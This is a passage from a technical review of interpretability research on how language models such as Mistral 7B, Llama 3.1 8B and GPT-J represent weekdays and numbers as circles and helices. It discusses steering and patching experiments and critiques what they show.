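All the interventions so far move the point to a position that belongs to one of the seven days. At those positions, later layers would give the same answer whether they read the angle or used a lookup table. The same problem arises with the twelve months, which would only require a longer table.

Engels and colleagues also tested other points in the plane at layer 5 of Mistral 7B. They tried 100 angles and distances from 0 to twice the circle's radius in steps of 0.1, for durations of two, three, four and five days. At each position they recorded which of the seven days scored highest, whereas the logit difference compares only two days. The results also show that the response does not depend on using the exact points that real prompts produce, since points well inside or outside the circle work too.

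They concluded that the model encodes the starting day in the angle. As the discussion of the seven-point circle explained, wedge-shaped regions would produce the same map, and a little geometry shows that a very ordinary lookup would have such regions. Suppose that a later layer treats each point as the nearest of the seven days. For a point at angle θ and distance r from the centre, the squared distance to the day at angle θₐ is

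r² + 1 − 2r cos(θ − θₐ)

Only the last term depends on the day, so at any distance from the centre, the nearest day is the one with the closest angle, and the regions are seven equal wedges that meet at the centre. Seven separate detectors, each measuring how far the point lies in the direction of its own day, would divide the plane in the same way. The small effect of distance on the top answer is therefore not evidence that later layers read the angle rather than use a lookup.

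The sweep could have helped distinguish the two without extra runs, because each run already produces a score for every day, not just a top answer. Researchers who steer Llama from one weekday to another, including a team at the interpretability company Goodfire, have since tracked how the output changes between the days.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether the model itself produces points between days. In the plots from ordinary text, the days mostly cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. They therefore gave Mistral 7B phrases that combine "very early" or "very late" with each day, and projected the activations into the plane of the unmodified day names. The "very early" version of a day lay towards the previous day and the "very late" version towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

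So the model can place a time between two days at roughly the expected point on the circle. Since such points occur in its normal operation, it is more plausible that something in the model handles them sensibly. But the test only observes activations at layer 30, without intervening on them, and on the weekday problems the model has copied the starting day elsewhere long before that layer. To test whether later layers use the circle's continuity, one could take the "very late on Monday" point at an early layer, write it into "Two days from Monday is", and see whether Thursday becomes more likely relative to Wednesday.

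### A circle for the answer

Engels and colleagues also looked for the answer at the last position of the prompt, where the model has to produce it. The main principal components show no circle there, because the starting day and the duration obscure it. They therefore fitted a regression with a separate marker for each starting day and each duration, and subtracted everything it explained. At layer 25 of Mistral 7B, the remainder showed the answers in order around a clear circle. The subtraction leaves such a circle intact because, from any starting day, the seven durations lead to each of the seven answers exactly once, so anything that depends only on the answer averages out in the regression and stays in the remainder.

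The same kind of regression suggested that MLPs compute the answer. For each model and task, Engels and colleagues took the ten attention heads with the largest effects on the result and tried to explain each head's output from the starting day or month and the duration. The answer is already present by layer 25, but for most of the heads before that layer, adding the answer to the regression improved the fit very little, so most of these heads do not seem to have supplied it. Exceptions included a layer 19 head on the month problems, where the explained share of the variance rose from 0.40 to 0.66. Engels and colleagues proposed that late MLP layers might use a version of the Clock or the Pizza. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about the starting day, because it rests on the shape of the activations and not on moving a point around the answer's circle.

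The experiments did not reveal the mechanism itself. An early version of the paper reports finding no small set of MLP neurons that carries out the Clock, and calls it "an open question to what extent models use multi-dimensional representations for algorithmic tasks". This is in tension with the abstract, which presents the circles as "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks". The published version still leaves to future work the question of "whether models use representations in ways that necessitate the representations are non-linear".

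## Steering around the ring of weekdays

Two papers from 2026 examined how the model responds between the days, a question Engels and colleagues had left open. Both worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and reached opposite conclusions. In May, Wurgaft and colleagues reported smooth transitions and concluded that the geometry of the activations shapes the model's behaviour. Gupta and colleagues found step-like transitions in October, and concluded that the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle, with nothing meaningful on the arcs between them.

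Much of the disagreement between the two teams seems to come from steering different things. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model's answer, at the end of the prompt and close to the output, while Gupta and colleagues mostly steered the weekday named in the text, near the start of the network.

### Two curves through seven clusters

Wurgaft and colleagues used 49 prompts such as "What day is two days after Monday?", covering every starting day and increments of one to seven days. They recorded the residual stream at layer 28, at the last token, just before the model answers. They averaged the activations by correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday. The seven averages therefore represent the answer rather than the starting day. The ring they form resembles the answer circle that Engels and colleagues observed at layer 25 of Mistral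 7B. Engels and colleagues intervened on a different circle, which represented the starting day.

Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the activations to 64 principal components and fitted a closed cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, that passes exactly through the seven averages. They placed each day on the curve by its angle in the first two components, so they did not impose the calendar order.

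They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each weekday and one for all other tokens together. They averaged the lists that shared a correct answer, then took the square root of each probability. The squares of these roots add up to one, so each list becomes a point on a sphere. The ordinary distance between two points measures how much their distributions differ. The outputs also form a ring, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to its neighbours.

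Before intervening, they compared distances along the two curves and found correlations of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. When they measured the activation distances in straight lines instead, the correlations fell to 0.89 and 0.53.

The weekday correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks. If two rings pass through the seven days in the same order at equal spacing, the distance between two days along each ring is proportional to the number of steps between them, whatever the rings' shapes. The comparison also includes points between the days, which come from the fitted curves rather than the model. The straight-line figure of 0.89 is more informative. On a flat, evenly spaced circle, straight-line distances would have a correlation of about 0.98 with distances along the circle. The lower value suggests that the ring bends out of its plane, so the days differ in more than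 two dimensions.

### The curve and the straight line

For each pair of days, Wurgaft and colleagues marked 50 points on each of two paths from the first day's average to the second's. One path followed the fitted curve. The other was a straight line, which is what researchers usually follow when they steer a model by adding a vector. The team wrote each point into the layer 28 activation and averaged the resulting outputs over 16 prompts.

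Steering along the curve moved the probability through the days in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Steering along the straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, the model gave words unrelated to the task more total probability than any single answer.

To measure how unnatural the outputs were, they compared each output p with the nearest point q on the output curve:

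D(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

This measure is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they overlap less. The researchers summed it over the 50 points of each path. They ran the same test on two tasks without a cycle, one about counting forward through the alphabet and the other about people's ages.

| Task | Departure along the curve | Departure along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
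| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curve did better than the straight line on every task, by a factor of 2.8 on average. For weekdays, however, the average departure at a single point is small on both paths, about 0.007 along the curve and 0.019 along the straight line.

Steering along the curve changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation, while steering along the straight line replaced the whole activation. This difference should hardly matter for weekdays, because the activations of 49 prompts can differ in at most 48 dimensions, all of which the 64 components cover. It could matter for ages, which had 909 prompts.

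Wurgaft and colleagues obtained similar results with structures that the model could not have learned in training. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave Llama the sequence of words along a long random walk across it. Steering along a surface fitted to the activations then moved the model's predictions along one axis of the grid with little effect on the other. They also tested a small network that predicts the frames of a video in which a car climbs a hill. This result is weaker support because they computed the "behaviour" from the distances between an activation and the average activations for each position, which guaranteed part of the match between activations and behaviour.

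### From the outputs back to the activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 target distributions along a path on the output curve and searched for activations that would make the model produce them. The search started from the straight line between the two days and was restricted to the first 32 principal components. They measured how closely the resulting path matched the activation curve, using an R² that equals one when the path lies exactly on the curve.

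The optimised path scored 0.77 for weekdays, against 0.42 for the straight line, and 0.75 for months, against 0.32. The match was weakest on the ages task, at 0.47 against 0.24. The search started on the straight line, so the bend came from the optimisation and not from the starting point, which counts in favour of the result.

However, many different activations could produce the same output. The search adjusted 32 numbers to match eight probabilities, only seven of which can vary independently because they add up to one. On every task except weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues added a small penalty to stop the search from drifting towards very long vectors that would also have produced the right outputs. Their R² compares the two paths only in the directions that the activation curve occupies, so it does not measure drift in other directions.

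We would expect some agreement between the two curves, because layer 28 is only a few layers from the end and the activations are taken at the position where the model produces its answer, so they largely determine the output probabilities. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* makes the general point that when a representation directly defines output probabilities, its natural geometry is the geometry of those probabilities. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the work, calls the match striking because the geometries of activations and outputs need not agree at all. That would be true of an arbitrary layer, but not of one this close to the output.

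### Smooth outputs from separate clusters

Goodfire describes the weekday data as seven clusters in each space. Suppose those clusters are the only structure, and the last layers score each day with a weighted sum of the activation's entries. (This ignores the remaining layers and a rescaling step before the output.) The fitted curve between Monday and Tuesday is fairly short and straight, so moving along it steadily lowers Monday's score and raises Tuesday's. The probability then shifts gradually from Monday to Tuesday, passing through an even split. This shift can occur even if the points on the arc between the two clusters don't represent anything in the model.

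The output curve would not reveal the difference. It passes through seven averages of the model's actual outputs, but a spline fills the gaps between them, and a smooth curve from "nearly always Monday" to "nearly always Tuesday" consists mostly of mixtures of the two days. A steered output that mixes the same two days will therefore lie close to the curve. The measure of naturalness thus rests on the assumption that intermediate outputs are natural. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the activation curve from data without labels but keeps the same output curve and measure, so its results have the same limitation.

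Separate clusters would also produce the jumps seen along the straight line. Suppose the days lie on a flat circle and each day's score, for a point on the circle, is g times the cosine of the angle between that day and the point. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, those two days would each score about 0.05g, while Tuesday and Wednesday would each score about 0.20g. A model that used only the angle would therefore still pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, but with less confidence. If each day instead had its own direction, Monday and Thursday would have equal top scores at the halfway point and the days between them would score zero. The probability would then jump straight from Monday to Thursday, as Wurgaft and colleagues observed.

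A steering path that passes near each day's cluster in order is enough to explain the smooth change in outputs. A useful control would be to fit a closed curve through seven answers with no natural order, such as seven animals, and steer along it. If the outputs changed just as smoothly, smoothness would not be evidence for a continuous ring. The experiments do show that the output depends on these activations, and that an intervention works better if it stays near activations the model normally produces, which is useful for controlling a model. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate the output directly. They leave for future work the study of intermediate quantities that the model would still have to use in a computation.

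The clusters can also be in calendar order without the model having a component that uses that order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circle of months to a symmetry in text, where the chance of two months occurring together depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this kind of symmetry produces such shapes in simpler word-embedding models.

### Steering the day named in the text

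Gupta and colleagues wanted to leave more of the network between the intervention and the measurement, so they fitted a closed curve in the same way at layer 2, on the weekday's own token, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They chose sentences that do not ask for a day because a question about weekdays might force the output into seven categories. The seven days receive about 74 per cent of the next-token probability in the arithmetic prompts and 2 per cent at the end of these sentences.

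Steering the activation around the curve in equal steps, with the rest of it held fixed, changed the output little near each day and quickly between days. The residual stream at layer 28 showed the same pattern, so it is not just a product of converting logits into probabilities. The contrast between the days and the arcs connecting them also grew from layer to layer.

They then measured sensitivity directly, as how much the layer 28 residual stream changes for a very small change at layer 2. The next table gives the sensitivity at points between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference.

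| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

A component that reads the angle of a perfect circle would respond equally everywhere along it and score 1 in the top row. A lookup table with sharp borders would score far higher than any of these models. Llama and Mistral fall between the two, while GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, shows only a weak effect. In Llama, the regions of low sensitivity also extend inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel, which gives the paper its title.

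Gupta and colleagues interpret low sensitivity as a sign that the model normally produces activations in that region. Earlier experiments had found that small changes to ordinary activations often have little effect until they cross some boundary, after which the effect grows quickly. On this interpretation, the model normally produces activations near the seven days but not along the arcs between them. Gupta and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows what causes these plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies activations the model normally produces. They also checked whether the tokens for the day names explain the pattern. Excluding those tokens from the output made the effect much smaller, but the seven peaks remained.

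A component could read the angle even if the changes far downstream are step-like. An attention head could copy the point's coordinates faithfully, and later MLPs could then round this continuous quantity by pushing the result towards the nearest day. The contrast grows gradually across layers, which fits this account as well as it fits one in which the network uses seven separate states from the start.

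The most direct comparison between the two papers is in an appendix, where Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on the arithmetic prompts of Wurgaft and colleagues. They steered either the weekday in the question or the answer at the last position. Steering the weekday produced the correct new answer about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14, and never from layer 22 on. Steering the answer did nothing before layer 18 and worked 83 per cent of the time at layer 31. The output changed in steps when they steered the weekday at layer 2 and smoothly when they steered the answer at layer 28. Stepped and smooth changes therefore both occur in the same model on the same questions, so the two papers' measurements may both be correct.

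That comparison changes both the layer and the quantity, since one ring represents the day in the question and the other represents the answer, so it cannot show on its own which change makes the steering smooth. Gupta and colleagues attribute the smoothness to the small number of remaining layers. The contrast grows across layers after a single intervention, which supports their explanation.

### Whether anything occupies the arcs

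If the ring is continuous, some inputs should produce activations between the days. Engels and colleagues suggested that time of day could do this, because "very late" on a day moved the activation towards the next day. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences that give a clock time and a weekday. They found the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all of the variation between clock times (99.8 per cent) lay outside the weekday plane.

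They then moved the weekday's activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and measured the hour that the model predicted. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size off the ring, in the direction that separates "late" from "early", moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is good evidence that the model does not use the weekday ring to predict the time of day. The experiment does not test whether a late hour on Monday shifts the day slightly towards Tuesday when the model does a weekday calculation.

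Doubt between two days does not seem to explain the arcs. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varied how strongly they favoured one day. As the balance became more even, the activations at the end of the sentence moved towards the centre of the ring. At an even split, their average radius was 21 to 27 per cent smaller. They mostly stayed on one day's side and did not travel along the arc. Wurgaft and colleagues had found something similar in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. When they asked about increments of up to 20 days, the model became less certain, and the activations formed a separate ring for each range of increments.

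This evidence is weakest for neighbouring days, where an arc would make most sense. A sentence that leaves open whether the day is Monday or Wednesday should not produce an activation midway along the arc between them, because Tuesday lies there. Monday and Tuesday are the informative pair, but their clusters were too close together to separate cleanly. The activations were also scattered. For days two apart, Gupta and colleagues report that the activations were offset from the nearest spoke by about a fifth of the distance between days. If that is an average, it is not far below the quarter expected if activations were spread evenly around the ring.

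For their last test, they collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, and plotted the layer 28 activations in the weekday plane. The points for any one day had a spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart, so at first sight the arcs between days seem well populated.

To find out why, they replaced the weekday at the end of every excerpt with each of the other six days and kept the preceding text, so that each context had seven activations. Subtracting the average of the seven removes any shift that moves them all by the same amount in the same direction, but it doesn't remove a rotation around the ring. After the subtraction, the spread fell to 0.23 radii and seven clear clusters appeared in the same orientation across contexts. Most of the scatter therefore came from contexts that shift the whole ring, not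 from days that lie partway towards their neighbours.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the arcs do not correspond to meaningful intermediate values, though they do not consider the circular arrangement itself spurious. Their evidence supports this conclusion fairly well for the seven day names, but every weekday excerpt ended in one of those names, so the test could not find other words that might lie between them. Engels and colleagues had seen "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral 7B, but nobody has yet moved a weekday activation to that point to test whether the model treats it as the weekend.

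This conclusion may not extend to other shapes. Gupta and colleagues note that a concept with only seven values is especially likely to look discrete, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a curve that is not circular. Llama 3.2 had to infer the average of a series of random numbers, and steering along the curve moved the predicted average while largely preserving the spread. The average can take any value, so intermediate points on the curve have a clear meaning. But like Gupta and colleagues, they steered at the last layer, so there were no later layers to use the curve.

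## Replacing a number with its fitted helix

Good controls are hard to run with only seven weekdays, because holding some back for testing leaves very few to train on. Numbers are easier to work with because a formula with a handful of coefficients has to fit a hundred of them. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies how three language models represent the number a in the problem a + b, where a and b run from 0 to 99. Its experiments extend the patching method used in the work on weekday circles, which Tegmark also contributed to.

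The models were GPT-J (an older model with 6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each treats every number in this range as a single token. GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent of the 10,000 addition problems correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent. Kantamneni and Tegmark focused on GPT-J because its MLPs are simpler, then traced which of its components process the number.

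### The formula

They first applied a Fourier transform to the residual stream after GPT-J's first layer, across the numbers up to 360, and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. These periods suit decimal numbers, since the last digit repeats every ten and a wave of period 2 separates odd from even. The activations also have a roughly linear component. Their projection onto the direction in which they vary most rises steadily from 0 to 99 and then jumps at 100, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently.

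Choosing the periods took some judgement. The peak at period 2 disappears if the transform covers 361 numbers instead of 360, probably because a wave of period 2 fits a whole number of times into 360 but not into 361. Kantamneni and Tegmark added period 100 partly because that component was large and partly because people count in base ten.

They combined the line and the four periods in one formula:

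h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Here h(a) is the predicted activation and B(a) is a list of nine values. The matrix C has nine columns, each a direction in the residual stream, and the prediction is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its value in B(a). A line and one circle would make an ordinary helix, while four circles that share one line make a generalized helix.

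For the number 37, the values are:

| Part of the formula | Position of 37 | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | odd, so 180° | −1 | 0 |
| Period 5 | remainder 2, so 144° | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| Period 10 | remainder 7, so 252° | −0.309 | −0.951 |
| Period 100 | 37 hundredths of a turn, so 133.2° | −0.685 | 0.729 |

With the linear term in front, B(37) = [37, −1, 0, −0.809, 0.588, −0.309, −0.951, −0.685, 0.729].

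The short periods encode the last digit. The numbers 37 and 47 have identical values at periods 2, 5 and 10 and differ only on the line and the largest circle. The numbers 37 and 38 are 3.6 degrees apart on the largest circle but 36 degrees apart on the circle of period 10. The sine of period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the formula's values vary.

### Fitting the helix

The formula doesn't specify C, so Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated it for each layer by linear regression. GPT-J processes text from left to right, so its activation at the first number cannot depend on the second. Each layer therefore has only 100 activations to fit, one for each value of a. Kantamneni and Tegmark first expressed these activations in 100 principal components, which loses nothing because 100 points span at most 99 dimensions around their average. For each component, they found the nine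 weights that best reproduce its values across all the numbers, then converted the result back to the 4,096 entries of the residual stream.

Regression always returns a best fit, even when that fit is poor. Putting the fitted vectors into GPT-J tested whether the helix kept the information the model uses.

### Patching in the fitted vector

Suppose the problem whose answer they want to restore is 37 + 25. The test has three steps:

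1. Run GPT-J on a different problem with the same second number, such as 12 + 25, and record its score for 62, the answer to the original problem.
2. Run 12 + 25 again, but at one layer replace the whole activation at "12" with the fitted vector h(37).
3. Measure how much the score for 62 has risen.

They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of problems, all of which the model answers correctly. The measure uses the score of only one token, so it would also rise if a patch raised the scores of all numbers together. Comparisons between patches are therefore more informative than the size of any one effect.

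The table gives the largest average rise at any layer of GPT-J for the fitted helix and four other replacements.

| What replaces the activation | Rise in the answer's score | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| The real activation for 37 | 8.34 | 100% |
| The helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| The first nine principal components of the real activation | 6.13 | 74% |
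| A polynomial of degree nine | 3.09 | 37% |

The comparison with principal components is the most informative. By definition, no other nine directions reconstruct the activations with a smaller squared error, so the helix reproduces the activations no better than the principal components do, and probably worse. Yet it moves GPT-J further towards the right answer, so it must capture more of what the later layers use.

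The polynomial has as many coefficients as the helix, but it can change direction at most eight times, while a wave of period 10 changes direction about twenty times between 0 and 99. The polynomial can therefore fit the line and the largest circle but not the last digit, which suggests that much of the helix's advantage comes from its short periods.

The circles do nearly as well without the line, but this doesn't show that GPT-J ignores a number's size. Between 0 and 99, the period 100 sine has a correlation of about −0.78 with the line, so it can partly replace the line when the line is missing.

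Kantamneni and Tegmark found similar results for the second number in the problem. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the helix and the circles also beat the other fits for most choices of how many periods to include.

### Controls

A formula with nine coefficients might be flexible enough to fit anything. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that the formula for 37 had to match the activation for some other number. The shuffled helix had no meaningful effect on the answers. This control, which the weekday experiments lacked, shows that numerical order is present in the activations and that the formula is not flexible enough to fit an order that isn't there.

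They also fitted the helix to 80 per cent of the numbers and used that fit to patch in vectors for the other 20 per cent. The helix and the circles still beat the principal components. This is strong evidence that the formula describes a regularity, because the fitted vector for a held-out number came entirely from the pattern of the others.

In a third check, they left out the ten numbers that end in 3 and fitted a helix using only the period of 100. When they projected the real activations of the missing numbers onto it, each landed roughly where it should. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95. This test involved no intervention, so it supports the claim that the numbers lie on a continuous curve, but not that any part of the model uses the curve.

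The weekday experiments also left open whether the model depends on the circle when the rest of the activation is intact. For numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark removed only the helix directions from the activation. This harmed addition about as much as removing the entire activation. So GPT-J needs the helix directions for addition, and the rest of the activation has no adequate copy of the number. A useful comparison would be to remove nine other directions along which the activation varies just as much, since a large enough disturbance might harm the answers for unrelated reasons.

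These results do not settle whether the later layers use the helix's angles or a lookup table with a hundred entries. The formula can produce a vector for 37.5, but all the patched values were whole numbers. A table that matches each vector to the nearest entry would also respond correctly to a good reconstruction of 37, even if the helix was fitted without 37.

### Other tasks

Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the comparison on five other tasks in GPT-J. Integer division by 5 discards the remainder, so 37 gives 7.

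| Task | Helix | Circles | Principal components | Polynomial | Real activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, a + b | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| Subtraction, a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| Integer division of a by 5 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 (even numbers only) | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
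| Solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

The helix achieves 95 per cent of the full effect on subtraction. It does worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. On integer division and multiplication, it is also hardly better than the polynomial, so the short periods contribute little. The remainder task has only two possible answers, and all its effects are too small to rank the fits with confidence.

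GPT-J's activation at the number a is the same in most of these tasks. Every prompt except the one for x − a = 0 begins "Output ONLY a number." followed directly by a, and GPT-J processes a before it reaches the operation. The helix therefore describes the same activations for addition and multiplication, and it does worse on multiplication because the later layers use something that it leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly conclude that the helix is enough for addition but that other tasks may use additional structure.

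To solve x − a = 0, the model only has to repeat a. Even the nine principal components achieve 71 per cent of the full effect on this task, perhaps because copying relies on details of the token that have little to do with its numerical value.

Other models and tasks give similar results. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. Its activations for the numbers lie on a curve, but patching them along a single straight direction was enough to change which number it chose. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied the last token of addition and subtraction prompts, where the model is about to answer. They identified a set of directions that controls the answer, then tested the 11 that best match periodic features. Those 11 recovered 84 per cent of the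 effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23 per cent in the newer Gemma4-12B. This result concerns the answer rather than the operand, but it is a reason not to assume that every language model relies on a helix. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that probes trained on addition also steer Llama's answers about hours, months and weekdays, so periodic features matter in that model beyond plain sums.

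### Why a periodic spectrum is weak evidence

The Fourier peaks that led Kantamneni and Tegmark to the helix would not have been convincing by themselves. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained system they examined, including older word embeddings, which are not language models. They also found the peaks in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people favour round numbers.

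They then trained several networks of a few hundred million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text, and tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder from its embedding. They scored the probe on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect classification. For the remainder after division by 10, which is the last digit, the probe scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings and 78 on a modern recurrent network's. It did no better than guessing on the embeddings of an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, even though the LSTM's period-10 component was stronger than the transformer's.

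This can happen because the strength of the period 10 component measures only how far apart the averages of the ten last-digit groups are, not how widely the numbers in each group scatter around their average. In the LSTM, the scatter was so large in some directions that the groups overlapped.

Fu and colleagues illustrate the point with an artificial embedding that has just one entry:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

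If A is 5 and B is 0.03, then 37 becomes 35.09, 47 becomes 35.12 and 38 becomes 40.09. All numbers that end in 7 lie close together, and a linear classifier can easily pick them out. If B is 31 instead, 37 becomes 128 and 47 becomes 159, and numbers such as 38, 41 and 42 fall between them, so a linear classifier does barely better than guessing. The strength at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends only on A.

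They use this construction to prove that strength at a period does not guarantee separable remainders. The proof is slightly weaker than it sounds, because a spectrum can have strength at a period without having a peak there. For example, when A is 1 and B is 10, the formula returns n, and the spectrum of a straight line has some strength at period 10 but no peak. The LSTM is better evidence because its spectrum has clear peaks.

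They also changed the training text to find the source of the two properties. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, the transformer's embeddings kept their peaks but the probe's score fell to chance. When they kept realistic sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated text, the last-digit score fell from 85 to 29. The peaks can therefore come from frequencies alone, while separable remainders depend on the context in which numbers appear. Architecture also matters, since adding residual connections to the LSTM raised its last-digit score from chance to 39.

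Fu and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues' modular addition study as an example of inferring too much from a spectrum. That seems unfair, because the study also removed individual frequencies and measured the damage. The criticism does not undermine the helix in GPT-J either, because its evidence comes from patching in vectors for individual numbers. Large pretrained models also generally pass the stricter test of decoding remainders with a probe. Fu and colleagues report near-perfect probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, although a successful probe shows only that the remainder is decodable.

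### Sinusoidal probes and arithmetic errors

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built the periodic structure into the probe itself in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. Their probe compared a number's embedding with a learned mixture of sines and cosines for every candidate from 0 to 999. It identified numbers absent from its training data almost perfectly in most of the models tested, while a straight-line probe did much worse. When the embeddings were shuffled, the sinusoidal probe's accuracy was zero.

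The exception was OLMo 2 32B. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern, and the probe did poorly on it. The model still made errors on only 0.05 per cent of additions and 0.37 per cent of subtractions, so a model does not need sinusoidal input embeddings to be good at arithmetic. OLMo's later layers may still convert the numbers into a sinusoidal form.

Kadlčík and colleagues also tested whether models make more errors on numbers that the probe misreads. Such numbers were involved in 41 per cent of OLMo 2 13B's addition errors, but in a far smaller share of the Llama models' errors. Interpreting these percentages requires knowing how many problems contain a misread number. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Only 4 occurs in the addition task, where it was in about 0.4 per cent of the problems but 4.6 per cent of the errors. In subtraction, misread numbers were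 not overrepresented among the errors, appearing in about 0.6 per cent of the problems and 0.4 per cent of the errors.

They then adjusted the four embeddings until the probe decoded them correctly. The error rate fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent on additions involving those numbers, and from 8.5 to 7.7 per cent on multiplications. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it covers only four numbers in one model, and Kadlčík and colleagues call its scale anecdotal.

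Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the probes to every layer of six models. In Llama 3.2 3B, a probe for the correct result of a calculation succeeded more often when the model went on to answer correctly. They suggest that the precision of the sinusoidal pattern may determine the model's accuracy. A simpler explanation is that a model that answers wrongly often has not computed the correct result, so even a good probe would not find it. Their results for division fit their suggestion poorly. In 94 per cent of the division problems that the model got wrong, the probe recovered the correct result from at least one layer, so the information was present but did not determine the answer.

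The experimenters also pushed activations towards vectors that the probe decodes as the correct result, which corrected up to 30 per cent of multiplication errors and 42 per cent of division errors. This shows that later layers can use a result represented in this form. But the experimenters supplied the correct answer and chose the most effective strength of push for each layer, so the corrections do not show that imprecise waves caused the errors.

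Small models' errors in multiplication offer a further hint. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found that when Qwen3.5-2B gets the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit has the same parity as the correct one 92.7 per cent of the time, against 44.4 per cent by chance. We would expect this if the model tracked parity separately and more reliably than the exact digit, as a code with its own period 2 component would allow. Llama 3.2 3B and a small Gemma model showed no such pattern, though both were also much less accurate. Bolton and colleagues observed only the outputs, and they propose activation patching between problems that differ in parity as the next step.

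## Which layers read the number helix, and how they add

GPT-J produces its answer to "37+25=" at the last token, so any information it uses from the helices at "37" and "25" has to reach that position. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced that information there. They claim that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all add with the Clock, the algorithm Nanda and colleagues proposed for small networks. They have good evidence about which layers read the helices, but much less evidence that those layers add by rotation. Other researchers who examined some of the same models describe the process quite differently.

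### Adding the angles

A number has an angle on each of the helix's four circles. In a Clock, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles.

| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 25 | Sum of the angles | What it implies about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360°, or 0° | It is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432°, or 72° | Its last digit is 2 |
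| 100 | 133.2° | 90° | 223.2° | Its last two digits are 62 |

The model could find 62 from the circle of period 100 alone if it read the angle exactly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart there, so a small error gives 61 or 63. It needs the shorter periods to determine the last digit. The method never carries a 1, because adding 7 and 5 on the circle of period 10 goes past a full turn and ends at 2, and the circle of period 100 works with whole numbers rather than digits. 62 and 162 are at the same point on every circle, so the linear part of the helix has to distinguish them.

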